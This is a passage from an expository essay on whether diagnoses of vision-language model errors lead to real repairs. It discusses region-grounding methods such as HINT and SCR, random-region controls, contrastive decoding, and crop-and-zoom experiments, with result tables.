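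Even the company would have trouble tracing an error caused by something missing from the training data. When LLaVA-1.5 called a zebra a giraffe, an influence method could have scored the giraffe pictures in the model's training set, but not the zebra pictures that would have prevented the mistake, because they weren't in the set.

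## Whether a diagnosis leads to a working repair

An engineer who can't trace an error to the training data may still be able to repair the model. A successful repair also seems to confirm the diagnosis that led to it, but many changes to a model help for reasons unrelated to the suspected fault. A repair is good evidence only if it does more than the same effort aimed elsewhere:

specific gain = gain from the repair − gain from the same repair aimed elsewhere

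In one model, Zhang's training of the attention heads that compare two pictures improved performance by only about 3.5 points more than training random heads. Zhang also trained other heads that had about as much attention between the two pictures as the selected heads. In three of four comparisons, this helped about as much as training random heads, so the selected heads' small advantage probably didn't come just from how much they attend to the other picture.

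The control can also be a set of errors without the diagnosis being tested. When Veikherman and colleagues boosted attention to the object in question, the correction rate was about twice as high for errors diagnosed as utilization failures as for the others.

### Training models to rely on the right regions

Researchers learned that such controls were needed when they tried to reduce VQA models' reliance on language priors. Heat maps suggested that the models often relied on parts of a photograph that people would ignore. If that was why the models defaulted to the usual answer, training them to rely on the relevant parts should help.

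In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested this with UpDn, a model that detects objects in a photograph and then uses attention to weigh them. They used the human maps from Das and colleagues, which covered about 6% of the data, to score how much each object mattered to people. The model's own score for an object came from gradients:

importance of object r = Σᵢ ∂o / ∂rᵢ

Here o is the model's score for the correct answer, and the rᵢ are the numbers that describe the object. Whenever the model ranked two objects in the opposite order from people, training added a penalty equal to the difference between the model's two scores.

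This method, HINT, raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP, the test with reversed answers, from 39.49% to 46.73%. Applying the same penalty to the attention weights left accuracy at 39.37%. Selvaraju and colleagues argued that a model can attend to the right object without using it to answer, whereas gradients measure what the answer depends on. They concluded that HINT made the model "right for the right reasons".

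*Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) describes a case in which the UpDn model was asked what a man was eating. It focused on his banana but answered "hot dog", a much more common answer in training. The paper's method, SCR, finds the object that most supports the correct answer, then penalizes wrong answers that rank above the correct one and depend more on that object. With objects chosen from people's written explanations, accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.7% to 49.5%.

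When Wu and Mooney chose the objects automatically, from words in the question and answer, accuracy still reached 48.5%. In hindsight, this was suspicious, because the automatic choices included only 57.1% of the objects chosen from the explanations.

### The same gain from random regions

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran the missing control. They trained UpDn with both methods using the original scores, reversed scores that ranked the objects people ignored as most important, and random scores.

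| Training | VQA-CP, test questions | VQA-CP, training questions | VQA-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 40.1% | 84.0% | 64.4% |
| HINT, relevant regions | 48.2% | 73.9% | 61.3% |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 71.2% | 60.3% |
| HINT, random regions | 48.1% | 72.0% | 59.5% |
| SCR, relevant regions | 49.1% | 75.9% | 61.3% |
| SCR, irrelevant regions | 49.2% | 75.7% | 59.1% |
| SCR, random regions | 49.1% | 70.0% | 61.4% |
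| Penalty for any answer, no regions | 48.9% | 78.0% | 62.6% |

The specific gain was at most 0.2 points. Drawing new random scores on every pass through the data made no difference either. The versions of each method also tended to get the same questions right and the same ones wrong, agreeing on about 90% or more of them.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to forgetting. All the methods lowered accuracy on the training questions, so the models may have partly forgotten the usual answers. In VQA-CP, "no" is more common than "yes" in training and less common in the test, so a model that becomes less biased toward "no" automatically scores higher. Nearly all the gain came from yes/no questions, where HINT raised accuracy from 41.1% to 65.2% with relevant regions and 66.9% with random ones. Counting questions, which depend heavily on the picture, hardly improved.

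To test this explanation, the researchers added a penalty that uses no information about the picture and pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, toward zero. The penalty worked about as well as the methods that used human maps when applied to only 1% of the training questions.

HINT improved the heat maps slightly. With the human maps, the correlation between the model's importance scores and people's rose from 0.01 to 0.10. But for 70% of the model's correct answers, the object that most influenced the answer was not among the three most relevant ones. A repair can therefore improve both the explanation and the accuracy without one causing the other.

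This result fits the idea that language priors cause errors better than the idea that looking in the wrong place does, because weakening the priors was enough to raise the score. But any push toward "yes" would also raise the score on a test with reversed answers. VQA-v2 is a useful check because its usual answers stay the same, and scores there fell. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small gain on VQA-v2, but they had also continued ordinary training on questions without human maps.

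A high score on VQA-CP is also weak evidence of good visual reasoning because a model can answer correctly without relying on the relevant objects. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, measured how often UpDn did this. On VQA-CP, it answered 14% of the questions correctly while relying on those objects and 36% correctly without relying on them.

### Region training that passed the control

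Human importance maps can still be useful in training. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) trained the UpDn model to answer correctly from the relevant objects alone, to have low confidence when given only irrelevant ones, to assign irrelevant objects low importance, and to match people's importance scores. The table shows accuracy on test questions whose answer distribution differs from that of the training set.

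| Questions | Ordinary training | Human regions | Random regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated scenes (CLEVR-XAI) | 36.8% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| Photographs (GQA) | 31.8% | 34.9% | 29.9% |
| Photographs (VQA-HAT) | 28.8% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

Random regions lowered accuracy, probably because they trained the model to be unsure even when the evidence was present. Comparing the human maps against that lowered accuracy would exaggerate their value. A fairer control is a model trained to answer from random subsets of the objects, without the other goals. It reached 39.1% on the computer-generated scenes, so the human maps added about 4.7 points there. Accuracy also rose on questions with the usual answers, which forgetting would not explain.

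The gains on photographs were only two to three points, perhaps partly because the data is noisy. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, a 2024 paper on flaws in such tests, points out that object detectors often miss the relevant object, and training cannot teach the model to rely on an object that was not detected.

Ying and colleagues also found that agreement with human maps predicted correct answers when the model's explanation was faithful, but made essentially no difference when it was unfaithful. Among the most faithful explanations, the model's answer was correct about 90% of the time when agreement was highest and about 12.5% of the time when it was lowest.

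### A tree of checks and matching remedies

Region training treats every question the same way. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, instead tried to choose a remedy for each question. They asked four open models factual questions about pictured celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals, such as where an insect is native to. They dropped any question that one of the models could answer when given a blank picture, which left 6,979 questions.

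To sort the outcomes, the researchers first asked the model to confirm the correct name and reject three wrong names of the same kind. If it passed, they asked the original question. If it answered wrong, they asked again with the name in the question. They also created examples of poor visual evidence by blurring and compressing some pictures until the model no longer recognized the subject.

| Outcome | Result of the checks | Remedy |
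|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | The model fails the name check | GPT-5 names and describes the subject |
| Visual-evidence failure | The model passes with the clear picture but not the degraded one | GPT-5 generates a clearer picture |
| Unrecallable fact | Adding the name to the question corrects the answer | The model names the subject, and GPT-5 puts that name in the question |
| Unknown fact | The answer is still wrong with the name | GPT-5 supplies one to three relevant facts |
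| Success | The original answer is correct | None |

Excluding the degraded pictures, the most common outcome was usually an unknown fact, at 51 to 64% for plants and animals and about 37% for the other subjects. Unrecallable facts made up 13 to 21%, which fits the earlier evidence that models can recognize a subject too late to recall facts about it. Unknown entities made up 6 to 26%. The best model's accuracy was only 21% on one set and 35% on the other.

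The name check can't prove where the fault lies. A model may confirm that an insect is a pale tussock moth but represent it too vaguely to recall anything about it. Adding the name also changes the question's wording, and that change alone may correct the answer. Rewording the question without adding the name would test this. Vo and colleagues call the labels operational and warn against reading them as causal.

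Running every check takes several tries and requires the correct name, so the researchers trained probes to predict the outcome before the model answers. The table gives the best average score for each decision. A perfect score is 100, and the score for guessing depends on how common each outcome is.

| Decision | Probe | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model recognize the subject? | 86.7 | 74.5 |
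| If not, is poor visual evidence the reason? | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| If so, will the model answer correctly? | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| If not, would adding the name help? | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The score of 97.0 is less impressive than it looks, because all the examples of poor visual evidence were artificially degraded and the pictures of unknown entities were not. A probe that only detected blur or compression would do well. The last probe performed close to chance, so the system could barely tell a fact the model didn't know from one it couldn't recall.

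The remedies nevertheless raised accuracy by 31 to 39 points. Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 6.3% to 45.6% on plants and animals and from 30.1% to 64.3% on the other subjects. In most settings, the largest part of the gain came from questions for which GPT-5 supplied facts. GPT-5 was asked for facts that would help answer the question, so those facts could include the answer.

Vo and colleagues included no control for the choice of remedy, such as assigning remedies at random or giving every question both the name and the facts. The last probe is so weak that supplying the facts every time might have worked as well. The gains therefore show that the remedies help, but not how much of the improvement came from diagnosing each question. Someone with access to GPT-5 could also have asked it the original questions, but the study does not report how well it would have answered them.

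### Damping the prior without retraining

Several popular repairs leave the model's weights alone. Contrastive decoding runs the model twice, once normally and once with a corrupted input that should make it rely more on its language prior, then subtracts part of the second result:

new score = (1 + α) × normal score − α × score with corrupted input

In the earlier example, the picture adds 1.0 to the score for "red" and the prior adds 1.5 to the score for "green". If a noisy picture removes the visual evidence and α is 1, the new scores are 2 × 1.0 − 0 = 2.0 for "red" and 2 × 1.5 − 1.5 = 1.5 for "green", so the answer changes to "red". The correction works only if the run with the noisy picture isolates the prior.

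Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested three versions of contrastive decoding: one that corrupts the picture, one the instructions and one the set of visual tokens. They asked models whether an object was in a picture and studied the "yes" answers. A useful correction should push against "yes" harder when the object is absent than when it is present.

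The version of the correction that used noisy pictures pushed harder against a false "yes" than against a correct one in 52.3% of random pairs, about as often as a coin flip would. The figures for the other two versions were 63.9% and 69.1%. But the 69.1% version raised the score for "yes" on average even when the object was absent, so it strengthened the false answers it was supposed to correct. From the eighth layer on, probes could detect whether the object was present, so the information for a better correction was available.

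Contrastive decoding reduced invented objects in captions, but Bendre and colleagues traced most of that gain to an accompanying rule that excludes improbable words. The rule makes the model choose its most probable word more often, and always choosing that word gave most of the same improvement. When they replaced the contrastive correction with random numbers of similar size, the captions were as good or better. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) had already called the method's gains on object questions misleading.

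These results are stronger evidence against the repair than against the diagnosis. Priors may well cause models to invent objects, but adding noise to the picture seems to be a poor way to isolate those priors. In *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026), training LLaVA-1.5 on examples where the picture is especially informative made it more robust to misleading text than contrastive decoding did.

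That training also increased attention to the visual tokens, but a model that attends more to a picture doesn't always use it more. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) found that blocking attention to the picture in the 100 heads that attended to it most had no more effect than blocking it in comparable heads. Blocking it in heads selected by a discovery score, however, lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.112. A repair that only boosts the heads with the most visual attention may therefore target the wrong ones.

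### What a zoom adds

Cropping and enlarging part of a picture has better support. *Look Where It Counts* (2026) tested a method for selecting the crop, using Qwen3-VL-8B and questions about the attributes of small objects. Accuracy was 70.4% without a crop and 71.4% with a random crop, so an extra view alone helped little. Accuracy was 85.2% with the crop the method selected and 67.8% with the crop it rated worst.

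Crops also help closed models. In *VisualNeedle* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro searched crowded scenes with a cropping tool. When the researchers secretly replaced the crops with random ones, the models did worse than with the real tool but better than with no tool. Some of the tool's benefit therefore didn't depend on cropping the right area, though a random crop can contain the target by luck.

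Even when a crop corrects the answer, it doesn't show why the original answer was wrong, because it adds detail, removes the background, spreads the object over more visual tokens and points the model to the right place all at once. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in three open models. They collected errors that a full-resolution crop of the right region corrected but a crop of a random region didn't. For each error, they then tried ways of showing the model the same region again that took less compute.

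The table gives the percentage of these errors that each one corrected, with the result for a random region in parentheses. The questions were about objects, and the models had first received a shrunken picture.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The region's original visual tokens a second time | 4 (1) | 9 (4) | 8 (1) |
| The picture with the background masked | 23 (9) | 38 (15) | 32 (15) |
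| A crop from the shrunken picture, not enlarged | 20 (2) | 27 (4) | 21 (2) |
| The same crop, enlarged | 67 (1) | 65 (2) | 74 (2) |

Enlarging the crop adds no information about the scene, so most of these errors came from spreading the pixels over too few visual tokens, not from missing pixels. In one example, an object was visibly purple in the small crop, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified the color only after the researchers enlarged the crop eightfold in each direction.

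The cause of the errors also depended on how much the picture had shrunk. When it had lost about 94% of its pixels, fixing 23 to 50% of the errors required new detail from the original, depending on the benchmark. That share was 12 to 23% when the picture had lost about 75% of its pixels. Allowing larger magnifications further reduced the need for new detail.

These findings complicate the division between representation and utilization failures. Repeating the original visual tokens rarely helped, which suggests that the encoder had not put the detail into a form the decoder could use. That differs from the VELens estimate that most errors on colors, materials and shapes were utilization failures, but the two studies used different questions, and repeating tokens is a crude way to make a decoder use them.

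For the red traffic light, an engineer could add an enlarged crop of the light to the original photograph and, as a control, an equally enlarged crop of a wall. But the crop of the light would also show which signal the question is about. To check whether that alone changes the answer, the engineer could add the same crop without enlarging it. If the small crop already changes the answer to "red", the model may have misread the question.

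Zooming can also make correct answers wrong. It did this to between 3 and 53 answers across the combinations of model, benchmark and picture size that Ge and colleagues tested. A tight crop can remove needed context. In *Look Where It Counts*, accuracy on questions about relative position was 72.4% with a crop that exactly fit the objects and 80.3% with the method's own crop.

### Repairs that need no diagnosis

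An engineer can also use more pixels, more training or a stronger model without first diagnosing the errors. For example, on V*, a benchmark of small details in large pictures, the two Qwen models answered at most 59% of the questions correctly with heavily shrunken pictures and 79 to 84% with full-size ones.

Adding a crop of the right region to the shrunken picture did better still, at 91 to 95%, and used far fewer visual tokens than the full-size picture. The crop at most roughly doubles the number of tokens in the shrunken picture, while a full-size picture needs about 17 times as many. But Ge and colleagues supplied the correct region, which a deployed system would have to find. *Learning to Look Again* (2026) trained a model to decide when and where to crop, based on how much each crop improved its predictions. It scored 7.57 points higher than a version trained with random labels,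 so some of the advantage remains when the system selects the crop itself.

Training a model broadly can work better than training only the parts a diagnosis identifies. Zhang's diagnosis was informative about the fault, but training only the diagnosed heads improved the models' ability to match parts less than training attention in every layer did.

Training a model to use a tool can also improve the model's own ability. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) therefore separates the gain due to cropping and the gain due to this improvement. A team that doesn't make this distinction might keep using crops that no longer help.

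Diagnosis is most useful when broad repairs are expensive or have stopped working. Someone using a small model can often switch to a larger one. But GPT-6.2 Astra is already one of the strongest public models, and running it again doesn't help with the few prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* that it consistently gets wrong. Outsiders can still give it enlarged crops of the right and wrong regions, but they can't resend its visual tokens and may not know how much the company's software shrank the picture.
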